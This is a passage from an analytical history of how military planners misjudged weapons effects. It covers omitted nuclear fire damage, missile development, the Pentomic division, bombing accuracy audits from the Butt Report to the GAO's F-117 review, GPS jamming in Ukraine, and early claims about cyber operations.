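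By 1960, blast was the effect that officers could predict, partly because planners had spent fifteen years funding research on it and very little on the other effect. The optimistic program office had a similar problem, but here every measurement was sound and the bias lay in what people chose to measure.

### One weapon over Washington

Eden illustrates the consequences of the omission with a single 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The figures come from her article *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004), which the blog post *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* excerpts at length, and from Burr's summary of it.

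| Distance from the Pentagon | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 0.7 miles (Pentagon City) | Overpressure of 36 psi, roughly that at Hiroshima's ground zero; asphalt melts and building interiors burst into flames |
| About 1.6 miles (Reagan National Airport) | A flash over 3,000 times brighter than a desert sun at noon; aircraft interiors and tires catch fire |
| Out to 3.5–4.6 miles | Within tens of minutes, a mass fire covering roughly 40 to 65 square miles |

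Almost nobody inside the fire zone would survive. Heat and carbon monoxide would kill even people who had escaped the blast in basements. The zone's outer limit is uncertain by about a mile, which changes the burned area by more than half.

Fire matters more as weapons get bigger. The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of a weapon's power, while the distance at which a surface receives a given amount of heat grows, in clear air, with roughly the square root. For a weapon twenty times as powerful as Hiroshima's, the blast distance is 2.7 times as great and the heat distance about 4.5 times, so the areas affected are about 7 and 20 times as large. Haze and the slower heat pulse of a large weapon reduce the heat figures, but the reach of heat still grows faster than that of blast. A method that counted only blast would have missed a growing share of the damage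 as the United States moved from kilotons to megatons (thousands of kilotons).

The amount of fire damage that planners left out is disputed. Burr reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast, which would mean four to twenty-five times the area. These estimates are too far apart to give much confidence in any one figure, but they are all well above zero, the figure planners were using.

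### Officials who noticed

Planners left out fire damage despite having been warned about it. In 1952 Brodie, by then at RAND, wrote a study with Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset. They expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. Officials as senior as Truman heard a briefing on the study.

The clearest challenge came in 1960, when a new joint staff under the head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, wrote the first unified plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that the plan's standard for destruction was so high that the damage to facilities at Hiroshima would not have met it. He was also certain there would be "many firestorms". Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that counting only blast was inflating the number of weapons required. George Kistiakowsky,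 the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower much the same. Eisenhower said privately that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me".

Burke was fighting the Air Force for influence over nuclear planning, which gave him a reason to find fault. Kistiakowsky had no such stake. Gates may have picked up the point from one of them, so the three complaints are not fully independent evidence. In any case, the administration was about to leave office. In June 1961 the planning staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur" and kept its method.

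That reply makes more sense given that the planners' job was to guarantee destruction. Suppose a planner needs a 90% chance of destroying a target, and the blast from one weapon gives 70%. The planner assigns two weapons, which together give 91% (1 − 0.3²). If fire would raise the first weapon's chance to 90%, the second is unnecessary, but the planner who ignored fire has still done what the order required. Leaving out an uncertain effect is therefore cautious when planning to destroy a target, but reckless when estimating civilian deaths or deciding how many weapons to buy.

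In the 1980s Brode and his colleagues developed a way to predict mass fires and argued that its predictions could be as reliable as those for blast. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, ended the research in the early 1990s. He did not believe that fire was predictable, and he also considered it "gravy" that did not need to be measured.

### Objections to Eden's account

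In a hostile review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) accuses her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only inertia. He points out that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed before the 1980s, so early planners had no fire damage figures to put in their tables. He also objects that she chose a burst height too low to show blast at its most effective.

He wrongly describes her example as a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level, an error Eden (2005) corrected in *Book Review on Fire*. She also denied alleging a conspiracy, and said she had argued against explaining the omission by organizational interests. But the line under the title of her magazine article says that ignoring fire let planners demand a far larger arsenal than necessary, which a reader could easily take for a motive. One document does suggest something more deliberate than a frame. In 1957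 John Morse, a naval officer at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed a study of such "bonus" effects and destroyed every copy.

Despite his mistake, Zimmerman is right about height. The Hiroshima bomb burst at about 1,800 feet, which scales up to nearly 5,000 feet for a 300-kiloton weapon. A burst at that height would spread serious blast damage over more of Washington than one at 1,500 feet. Brode concedes this but thinks 1,500 feet is a reasonable choice for crushing the Pentagon, which has several levels underground. The example is therefore realistic for that target, but it somewhat favors fire over blast when comparing damage across the city.

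Experts disagree about whether blast or fire damaged a larger area at Hiroshima, the most closely studied nuclear attack in history. Zimmerman says the survey maps show that blast destroyed a far greater area than fire did. Frankel and colleagues say the burned region extended well beyond the region of damaging blast. They are probably counting different degrees of blast damage.

Frankel and colleagues argue that planners had good reason to count fire, because it would have raised each weapon's calculated effectiveness. The government paid for years of work on predicting fire damage, but the results "were all judged failures" for military use. If so, planners left fire out partly in response to evidence. However, Frankel and colleagues also think a broad estimate of fire damage is possible even where a precise one for a particular target is not. A broad estimate would have been enough to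 answer Gates, who was asking how many weapons the country needed.

Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, acknowledges how much depends on the physics. She says she originally meant to stay neutral between the scientists, but Postol and Brode convinced her because their reasoning was simple and agreed with the historical data. She accepts that they could be wrong. She also considered whether planners had avoided the subject of fire because it was too horrible, and found no sign of this.

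The biggest gap in her account is the lack of a comparison with the British or the Soviets, which she could not make. If Soviet planners, with a different history and different experts, also left out fire, the difficulty of the problem would look like a better explanation than the American blast frame. She makes a strong case that the omission was large and lasted for decades, but her explanation for it, though plausible, is less secure.

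### Bombers before missiles

Planners also misjudged how the bomb would reach its target. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible and would remain so for many years, and that he wished the public would stop thinking about it. The first American intercontinental missile, Atlas, became operational in 1959. His forecast is hard to score because he gave no date and fourteen years might count as "many". His advice to stop thinking about such rockets was worse than the forecast, because work that takes fourteen years has to start early.

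Bush's skepticism was reasonable for the rockets of 1945. Germany's V-2 was costly and inaccurate, and carried about a ton of ordinary explosive. But Brodie had already seen in 1946 that with an atomic warhead, even a rocket far more expensive than the V-2 would be a cheap way to bombard a country, and a less accurate one would still do great damage. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012) notes that Brodie did not dwell on the subject.

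The Air Force agreed that long-range rockets would come eventually, but it put its money into bombers. In 1947 it cancelled its first project for an intercontinental ballistic missile, which would fly most of its course unpowered after a short rocket boost. It kept funding winged missiles, which flew more like pilotless aircraft. It revived the ballistic missile in 1951 as Atlas, which was required to carry an 8,000-pound warhead about 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time. Such a missile would have been enormous, and nobody knew how to guide it so precisely.

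The missile requirements were based on the heavy atomic warheads of the day. In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, a civilian Air Force official, set up the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann. By then weapons designers expected hydrogen bombs to become light enough for a much smaller missile. The committee reported in February 1954 that a warhead might weigh as little as 1,500 pounds. It also accepted a miss of two or three nautical miles, because a one-megaton warhead produces the same blast pressure 3.7 times as far away as a 20-kiloton one.

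With those two changes, Atlas went from barely possible to achievable in six to eight years, if the Air Force reorganized the program and gave it more money. The Air Force gave the missile high priority in March 1954, and tests in the Pacific that spring confirmed that lighter hydrogen bombs would work. In 1955 Eisenhower made the missile a top national priority.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, critics blamed the Air Force for delays in developing an intercontinental missile. Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) attributes the delays to officers' attachment to piloted bombers. This explanation has some merit, because the Air Force did not revisit its accuracy requirement until a civilian brought in outsiders. But an intercontinental missile built in 1950, with the warheads then available, would have been a poor weapon, so the Air Force could reasonably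 have preferred bombers at the time. Its mistake was failing to check regularly whether warheads had changed enough to justify building missiles. The missile offices could have asked the people designing the hydrogen bomb instead of having to predict it themselves, although secrecy made asking difficult.

### The Pentomic divisions

Planners made the opposite error about nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Eisenhower's New Look defense policy relied on nuclear weapons to hold down the cost of conventional forces. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 by 1960, while the Air Force got the largest share of the defense budget.

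In 1956 the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, announced the Pentomic division, designed for nuclear war. It replaced the infantry division's three regiments with five "battle groups" of roughly 1,400 men each, and reduced the division from about 17,000 men to fewer than 14,000. The groups would spread out so that one enemy bomb could not destroy more than one of them, come together quickly to attack through the gaps that American nuclear weapons had opened, and scatter again. The division had its own nuclear-capable rockets.

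Dispersal depended on equipment that the Army mostly lacked. Scattered units needed reliable long-range radios and vehicles to move in, but the infantry division's armored carriers could lift only one battle group at a time. The division commander also had to direct five battle groups, along with artillery, tanks and support units. Each battle group was too small to fight for long alone and too large for one colonel to control easily.

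A deeper problem was that the enemy would have nuclear weapons too. In 1955 a NATO air exercise called Carte Blanche simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, most of them over West Germany. The organizers estimated that about 1.7 million Germans would have died, not counting deaths from fallout. An army might have little left to defend after that. Armies would also probably lose soldiers faster in nuclear fighting than in conventional fighting, which weakened the hope that atomic weapons could replace soldiers.

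It is unclear whether the Army believed in its own design. A. J. Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986) describes a service trying to stay relevant under a president who saw little use for it. Taylor wrote in his memoirs that putting nuclear weapons into the division gave the Army a claim to a share of the arsenal. His 1959 book, *The Uncertain Trumpet*, attacked the reliance on nuclear weapons and called for stronger conventional forces. Doctrine and budgets therefore suggested a belief that the Army's own chief did not fully share. The administration, which was counting on the savings, was at least as responsible for the overestimate as the Army.

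The Army gave up the design without testing it in battle. Exercises had exposed the problems of command and movement, and Army planners had a replacement ready when President Kennedy took office in 1961. Kennedy wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons, and he approved the change that May. Each new division had three brigade headquarters, to which its commander could assign battalions as a mission required, and could fight with or without nuclear weapons.

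By then most American defense officials had correctly believed for fifteen years that the bomb was revolutionary. That belief did not help them work out how far a fire would spread or how light a warhead would become. It may even have done some harm on the battlefield, by making it easier to assume that nuclear weapons could also replace infantry.

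## Guided weapons: how combat results correct an estimate or fail to

Nobody could check an estimate of nuclear fire damage against a real nuclear war, but conventional bombing gave air forces thousands of chances to compare what they expected with what happened. They often made poor use of those chances. They were testing the claim that a crew can hit what it aims at. This claim was badly wrong for most of the Second World War but became much more accurate with guided weapons, which are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course towards the target.

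### The Norden bombsight

Between the world wars, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School taught that an industrial economy depends on a few critical factories, power stations and railways, and that bombers could win a war by destroying them. This would work only if crews could hit particular buildings from high altitude. Much of the instructors' confidence came from a bombsight that the engineer Carl Norden had developed for the Navy.

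A bomb dropped from 20,000 feet falls for more than half a minute and travels over a mile forward. The bombardier entered the altitude, the airspeed and figures for the type of bomb, then adjusted the sight to keep a crosshair on the target. The sight used those adjustments to calculate how the wind was moving the aircraft, steered through the autopilot and released the bombs at the calculated moment. It was no help if the bombardier could not see the target or the pilot had to dodge gunfire.

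Theodore Barth, president of the company that made the Norden bombsight, said a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. In 1940, the average Air Corps bombardier missed by about 400 feet in practice drops from 15,000 feet. Others said the sight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) traces that phrase to a few highly trained crews bombing on practice ranges.

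War planners were more cautious than the manufacturer. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the American air plan of 1942, assumed that half the bombs dropped from 20,000 feet would land within 1,000 feet of the target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 16% landed that close in 1943. Getting a given number of bombs within 1,000 feet therefore took about three times as many bombs as the planners had expected.

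### The Butt Report

Britain's Bomber Command began the war believing that bombers in tight formation could defend themselves in daylight. On December 14, 1939, five of 12 Wellington bombers failed to return from a patrol off the German coast, and a sixth crashed on landing. Air Commodore Bottomley, a senior staff officer, doubted that fighters had shot down any of them and praised the crews' formation flying. The Germans credited their fighters with shooting down five. Four days later, 12 of the 22 bombers that met the enemy failed to return, and commanders blamed crews who had straggled. That explanation was hard to disprove because formations usually break up under attack.

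Bomber Command nevertheless stopped these daylight attacks and began flying mainly at night. Before the war the Air Ministry had doubted that night bombers could do much against precise targets, but it now sent them against oil plants and railway yards. Most of the evidence that they were succeeding came from the crews.

In August 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named Butt check bomber crews' claims. Butt compared more than 600 night photographs taken from bombers in June and July with the places the crews said they had attacked. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon.

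About a third of the aircraft sent out never claimed an attack, so only about 22% of the force got within five miles. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews Butt counted as successful must have bombed open fields. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had estimated the previous October that between one in five and one in three of the aircraft he sent out attacked the primary target. That proportion is similar to Butt's, but Peirse was estimating attacks on the target itself, while Butt counted any aircraft that got within five miles of it.

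Butt acknowledged that crews had taken nearly half the photographs when they were not bombing, so he could use those only to check the navigator's reckoning. Peirse objected that such inaccurate bombing could not have caused the damage that Britain knew it had done. His deputy for operations, Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, pointed to bad weather and the small sample, and suggested that squadrons gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later ran Bomber Command, thought the cameras went to the best crews, which would mean Butt's figures overstated accuracy. Peirse's objection was the weakest, because Britain had little reliable evidence of damage. Postwar studies found that 49% of the bombs dropped in the year to May 1941 had fallen in open country.

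Commanders resisted for understandable reasons. Since the fall of France, bombing had been Britain's only way to strike directly at Germany, and Bomber Command was asking for a force of 4,000 heavy bombers. A commander also had to send crews out again the next night, and Peirse worried that any sign of official doubt would make them irresolute.

The report had an effect anyway because Cherwell could take it straight to Churchill. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, thought the figures might be very inaccurate, but agreed that navigation was perhaps the greatest problem his bombers faced. The air force put more effort into radio aids, training and specialist crews who marked targets for the rest. Progress was slow. With Gee, the first of the new aids, a crew could know only that it was somewhere in a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile wide, according to the Government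 of Canada's history of its wartime air force.

The Air Staff also chose bigger targets, proposing in September 1941 to wreck 43 German towns with a total population of 15 million. Its planners estimated from German raids on Coventry that this would take one ton of bombs a month for every 800 people, or 18,750 tons a month. They assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the right place, so they multiplied that figure by four. At three tons per aircraft and 100 flights per squadron each month, they needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers. Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

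Portal's planners had turned evidence of poor accuracy into an argument for more bombers. Churchill replied that perfect accuracy would have the same effect as quadrupling the force. He also reminded Portal that the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air raid casualties before the war but had never needed more than 6,000. He still supported a large bomber force, but objected to expressing confidence in it "in terms of arithmetic."

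Butt had corrected the estimate of how accurately bombers could hit their targets, but the Air Staff then relied on an untested estimate of what bombing cities would achieve. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the British attacks on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production. Morale fell, but most people kept going to work.

### American accuracy by day

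The Americans continued to bomb by day, and over the whole war in Europe about 20% of the bombs they aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle of 72 acres. The share peaked at 70% in February 1945. The survey attributed the misses to cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft guns, hurried training, and the formations that crews flew for protection, which spread the bombs out.

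Crews did improve when people measured their results. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* describes how analysts worked with the main American bomber force in England. In October 1942 less than 15% of its bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and two years later more than 60% did. The survey's overall figure is probably so much lower because it includes bombing through cloud. Both figures could be correct, and an officer defending the bombers would naturally have quoted the higher one.

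### Guided bombs before Vietnam

Some air forces already had a more direct solution in guided bombs. In September 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided bombs. The Americans had Azon, a bomb that a crew member could steer left or right by radio while watching a flare on its tail. Azon destroyed more than two dozen bridges in Burma, and its successors destroyed about twenty in Korea.

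These weapons stayed marginal for some good reasons. The operator needed clear weather and had to keep both the bomb and the target in view while the aircraft flew a predictable course. Allied ship crews learned to jam the German radio signals. The largest American guided bomb of the Korean War was dangerous to the crews carrying it, because a bomber in trouble could not safely get rid of it.

But those were faults in particular designs, and the Air Force could have spent the 1950s fixing them. Instead, it spent most of its money on nuclear weapons, whose power made accuracy seem less urgent, as with the Atlas missile. By 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had only two guided missiles for attacking ground targets, and no conventional weapon both accurate and powerful enough to destroy a strong bridge.

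### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

The bridge at Thanh Hoa carried a road and a railway over a river about 70 miles south of Hanoi. In April 1965 American aircraft attacked it with Bullpup missiles, which a pilot steered by radio with a joystick. *Getting Closer*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, explains that the missiles' 250-pound warheads were too light to do real damage. The next day 46 aircraft dropped about 300 unguided bombs, with no better results. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft.

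Accuracy against a small target is easiest to understand through a measure called circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle inside which half the bombs land. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands within a distance *r* is:

**1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)**

General John Vogt, who helped plan the campaign, put the CEP of unguided bombs in combat at 250 to 350 feet. A bomb's chance of landing within 10 feet of a chosen point is about 1 in 1,300 with a CEP of 300 feet and about 1 in 6 with a CEP of 20 feet. Reducing the CEP by a factor of 15 therefore gives about 200 times as many hits.

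Laser guidance produced a change on roughly that scale. A crew points a laser at the target, and a sensor on the bomb steers it towards the reflected light. According to *The Air War against North Vietnam* (2019), the Air Force's tactical warfare center thought early on that the system might improve accuracy by as much as 50%. If that meant halving the error, it would have quadrupled the hits, but the museum estimates that the laser kits made ordinary bombs 100 times more effective.

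Accounts of the 1972 attacks conflict. The Air Force Historical Foundation says twelve F-4 fighter-bombers, eight of them with laser-guided bombs, knocked down segments of the bridge on April 27. The Associated Press' *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972) credits a raid by sixteen F-4s on May 12, and reports that more than 1,000 aircraft had attacked the bridge before then and 30 had been lost. The usual explanation is that there were two raids. In April, cloud hid the bridge from the lasers, so crews damaged it with television-guided bombs, and in mid-May fourteen F-4s brought it down with laser-guided ones. The Americans lost no aircraft in either raid.

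If we accept that version, the guided raids brought down the bridge in 26 sorties, after 871 earlier sorties had failed. If guided bombs were no better than unguided ones, and each of the 897 sorties was equally likely to be the one that succeeded, the chance that the success would come in the last 26 is about 3%. If guided bombs were as good as their supporters thought, the chance of success within 26 sorties was perhaps 90%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 30, ten times the ratio for the candid testing office in the earlier example.

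The calculation is rough, because the 1972 crews also had heavier bombs and seven years of experience. *Dragons Jaw* (2021) stresses that repeated failures pushed engineers, analysts and aircrew to plan attacks together instead of relying on individual pilots' skill. Still, the evidence was unusually hard to explain away, because the target was the same, the earlier record was long and embarrassing, and a photograph showed whether the bridge was standing. Assessing a single bridge also required no sampling, so nobody could object to the choice of sample as Butt's critics could when they questioned which crews had carried cameras.

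### Ogarkov's early forecast

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, drew some of the boldest conclusions about American guided weapons. He argued that long-range guided weapons, sensors and computers were starting to work as a single system, which Soviet writers called a reconnaissance-strike complex. One part would find a tank column far behind the front and another would destroy it within minutes. Ogarkov said in 1984 that such systems could increase the destructive power of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

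He had little evidence to work from. The Soviets could study Vietnam and the wars in the Middle East, but nobody had used a complete system of this kind in battle. They paid close attention to Assault Breaker, an American research program to attack tanks deep behind the front with missiles carrying small guided munitions. The program got as far as demonstrations, but the United States never deployed the system as designed.

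Ogarkov was therefore largely right about the weapons' effect, but he expected the Americans to have the whole system sooner than they did. Dima Adamsky argues that Soviet officers habitually reasoned from broad theories of war, which probably explains much of this. Ogarkov also had a practical motive, because he wanted the Soviet Union to invest in electronics and an alarming account of American progress helped his case. Soviet officers recognized the change, but the Soviet Union could not match it. Its computer industry was well behind, and the leadership removed Ogarkov from his post in 1984.

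### What the 1991 Gulf War showed

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began a 43-day air campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Unguided weapons made up 92% of the munitions used, although television viewers saw laser-guided bombs fly into chosen buildings. Guided weapons accounted for 84% of the cost because a laser-guided bomb cost over $30,000, while an unguided bomb averaged $649.

The F-117 stealth aircraft became the symbol of the new accuracy. A former Air Force secretary said that hitting an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, but only one from an F-117. Senior officers at first put the aircraft's success rate at 90%. By 1992 a newer analysis had lowered it to about 60% of missions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis*. The Pentagon's report to Congress that year said 80%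 of the bombs had hit.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked this figure much as Butt had checked his. The auditors compared the 1,677 hits reported in the F-117 wing's own database with the video and remarks attached to them. They found that 535 of the hits, about a third, either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. Some remarks described a reported hit as a dud or as landing on the wrong bunker.

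The F-117 wing relaxed its rules for scoring hits during the war. In training, a bomb more than three feet off target was a gross error, and a drop without video counted as a miss. In combat, the staff counted a hit if the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. They also accepted some hits on the pilot's word alone, reasoning that the F-117 had shown superior accuracy, even though the hits were supposed to be the evidence for that accuracy. By contrast, analysts credited A-10 pilots with only one of every three tanks they claimed.

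The GAO's best-known figure needs careful reading:

| What the percentage measures | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped that hit | 55% | 80% |
| Planned strikes in which the aircraft dropped its bombs | 75% | 75% |
| Planned strikes that produced a hit | 41% | 60% |

Most of the strikes in which no bomb fell were cancelled because of weather. The covering letter compares the Pentagon's 80% with the last row, but it should be compared with the first. A commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs the last row, but it does not fairly test the Pentagon's claim about bombs. The 55% is also a worst case that treats every doubtful hit as a miss. Half of the reported hits with a recorded miss distance were within about 16 feet, close enough for a 2,000-pound bomb to wreck many targets. The Pentagon conceded that its 80% was exaggerated, but called even the low figure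 a "quantum leap" over earlier bombing.

The manufacturer Texas Instruments's slogan for its most advanced laser kit, "one target, one bomb", fared worse. In a sample of 20 targets, crews dropped at least two of these bombs on each target, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The GAO said it could not tell whether one bomb would usually have been enough. Some bunkers could survive a direct hit. Crews hit another bunker at least seven times, although video showed that the third and fourth bombs had already done enough damage. The sample therefore disproves the slogan as a description of the war, but crews dropped extra bombs partly because damage reports were slow and the concrete was tough.

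Defenders of the Air Force reasonably objected to the GAO's wider comparisons. The Spokesman-Review quotes an official named Frostic as saying that the more complex weapons had faced the toughest defenses. Aircraft look worse in a comparison if they are assigned harder targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that an earlier summary of the audit left the impression that stealth and guided weapons had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine belongs to an association that lobbies for the Air Force, but that impression would have been wrong. On the few bridges where analysts could separate the effects, crews needed substantially more unguided bombs than guided ones, although the guided bombs cost more in total.

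### The revolution in military affairs

The war convinced many American officials that they were living through a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, guided weapons and computer networks would together transform warfare. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range comparisons of American and rival forces, had followed the Soviet writing closely. A 1992 assessment by his office was fairly cautious and treated the revolution as just beginning. Others went further. Admiral William Owens, the second-ranking American officer in the mid-1990s, argued that networks of sensors could let commanders see almost everything important on a large battlefield.

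The Gulf War had supplied little evidence for Owens's claim, which was about knowing where to aim. The bombs had mostly worked when crews knew where to aim them. But coalition aircraft had no confirmed kills of mobile missile launchers, and planners had known about less than 15% of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities. More than 70% of the tanks in three elite Iraqi divisions were intact when the ground war began.

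The quick victory also gave people little reason to examine how favorable the conditions had been, though they would have done so after a defeat. The coalition had six months to prepare, the ground was flat and bare, the Iraqi air force mostly avoided battle, and Iraq did very little jamming. Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst, argued in 1996 that advanced weapons had been so deadly partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly. On that view, the same weapons would achieve much less against a skilled army.

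Budgets followed the more optimistic reading. The Pentagon's 1993 review of its forces cited guided bombs and stealth in the Gulf as reasons for its buying plans. A few years later the services had bought or were buying more than 300,000 guided munitions for over $58 billion. The purchase was probably sound, since the weapons were much better than those they replaced. In 1999, however, the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and an American bomber accurately hit it with five satellite-guided bombs.

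Afghanistan and Iraq at first seemed to prove the enthusiasts right. In late 2001 small teams of American soldiers directed guided bombs for Afghan allies, and the Taliban government collapsed within about two months. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and roughly two-thirds of the weapons dropped were guided. But before an attack in the Shahikot valley in March 2002, American surveillance of an area about ten kilometers across found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions there, according to Biddle.

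Both wars then turned into long insurgencies, in which guided weapons kept hitting what soldiers aimed at. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that artillery units had fired 87 guided Excalibur shells with errors under 10 meters and 87% reliability. But insurgents lived among civilians, and killing them accurately did not create a government that people would support. As Lin notes, these conflicts showed the limits of technology in achieving political objectives. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. The failed estimate concerned what accurate strikes would achieve, and twenty more years of improving accuracy would not have corrected it.

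### How China read the Gulf War

Chinese officers had a strong interest in the 1991 result because their army, like Iraq's, had large ground forces and much Soviet-designed equipment. Some Chinese commentators had expected the Americans to get stuck in a long and costly ground war. In January 1993 China's leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions", an instruction that became the basis for a long modernization.

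Chinese planners also studied how Iraq had let its enemy build up at nearby bases for months and had left American satellites and communications almost undisturbed. China therefore learned that it should acquire guided weapons and stop an opponent from using its own. Lin describes the resulting strategy as keeping American forces, especially aircraft carriers, far from the Chinese mainland. Chinese planners may have learned more from the war than American planners did, because they had to imagine themselves on the losing side.

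### Jamming in Ukraine

In 1997 the GAO reported some experts' warning that GPS-guided weapons might be vulnerable to jamming. Satellite guidance works through cloud and smoke, which block a laser. But the signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a transmitter can drown it out or imitate it to give the weapon a false position.

Excalibur, the shell that had done well in Iraq and Afghanistan, combines GPS with an inertial unit, which estimates the shell's position from its own movements. In DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's testers judged a newer version effective, with accuracy better than 10 meters and estimated reliability of 97%. Ukraine received these shells after Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, and they worked well at first. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* summarizes confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the hit rate fell from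 more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% within months. According to the assessments, Russian jamming caused the decline. The Washington Post, which obtained them, reported that Ukraine stopped using the shells that year.

The figures come from battlefield observers, so they are less exact than those from a test range. But poor counting is unlikely to explain such a large fall, and the mechanism is well understood. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* says that an American bomb with a satellite guidance kit can land within 5 meters of its target, but only within 30 meters if it loses the signal and must rely on inertial guidance. If both figures are treated as CEPs, the formula used for Thanh Hoa gives about one thirty-sixth as many direct hits on a very small target. A large bomb may still do damage from 30 meters away, but an artillery shell carries much less explosive and needs to land closer.

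The testers' 2014 estimate was probably right for the opponents the US Army was then fighting, who could do little to jam GPS. Russia had plenty of jammers and a strong reason to use them. The shell became nearly useless within months, so even a yearly review of its accuracy would have been too slow.

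## Cyber operations: judging a weapon that is secret and seldom seen

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, damage or manipulate an opponent's systems. Officers judging one rarely have anything to count that is as definite as the number of Ukraine's Excalibur shells that missed once Russia began jamming them.

### Why so little evidence exists

Attackers usually begin by getting into a network, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw. They may then spend months learning how the system works before they run a program designed to harm it. This depends on the defender not noticing. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about. A zero-day starts losing value the first time an attacker uses it, because the defender may spot it and the maker can then issue a fix.

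A military can test a missile in front of its rivals, but demonstrating a zero-day exploit may alert them to the software flaw it uses and let them fix it. An officer who claims to be able to switch off an enemy's air defenses has therefore probably never done so, and cannot prove the claim without revealing the method. The claim may also suddenly become false if the enemy updates its computers.

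Effects are also hard to see. If a cyberattack disables a radar, its operators may blame a worn part, and a government that finds an intrusion may prefer not to admit it. Attackers seldom publish their failures. One exception is the campaign that US Cyber Command began against the Islamic State in 2016, which American officials described as dropping "cyber bombs". *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov 2017) notes that by June 2017 *The New York Times* was reporting few tangible successes. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary who had ordered the campaign, later wrote that he was largely disappointed by the command's effectiveness.

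### Blitzkrieg, Pearl Harbor and the bomb

Because there were few results to judge by, people reasoned from earlier forms of warfare. In 1993 Arquilla and Ronfeldt, two analysts associated with RAND, published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" In an excerpt, *Cyberwar and Netwar* (1995), they suggested that cyberwar might be to the 21st century what blitzkrieg was to the 20th. Their model was the 13th-century Mongol army, whose mounted messengers kept commanders informed across hundreds of miles and helped them beat larger forces.

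Their definition of cyberwar covered sensors, smart weapons and jamming as well as breaking into computers, and the American capture of Baghdad in 2003 fits it fairly well. But the word later came to mean attacks through networks alone. The examples of the Mongols and the blitzkrieg don't support that narrower idea, since both relied on soldiers who could exploit what they knew.

The best-known warning is *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech that US defense secretary Leon Panetta gave to business executives in October 2012. He said attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor", he said. His main example of an actual attack was Shamoon, a virus that had made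 more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company useless two months earlier.

Shamoon was a serious attack, but it killed nobody. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* criticized Panetta's speech for presenting information as new when it had been public for weeks. Panetta was also asking Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill, so his speech, like Resor's testimony on Nike-X, is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what its analysts expected. He said "could" throughout and gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his warning for accuracy.

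Other people compared cyber attacks to air power, which also seemed to let an attacker bypass the enemy's army and strike the country behind it. Reid quotes General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces in the 1999 Kosovo war, suggesting that other measures might have made military force unnecessary. Reid takes this remark to be about cyber operations. Skeptics can also use the comparison to air power, because bombing cities seldom broke civilian morale.

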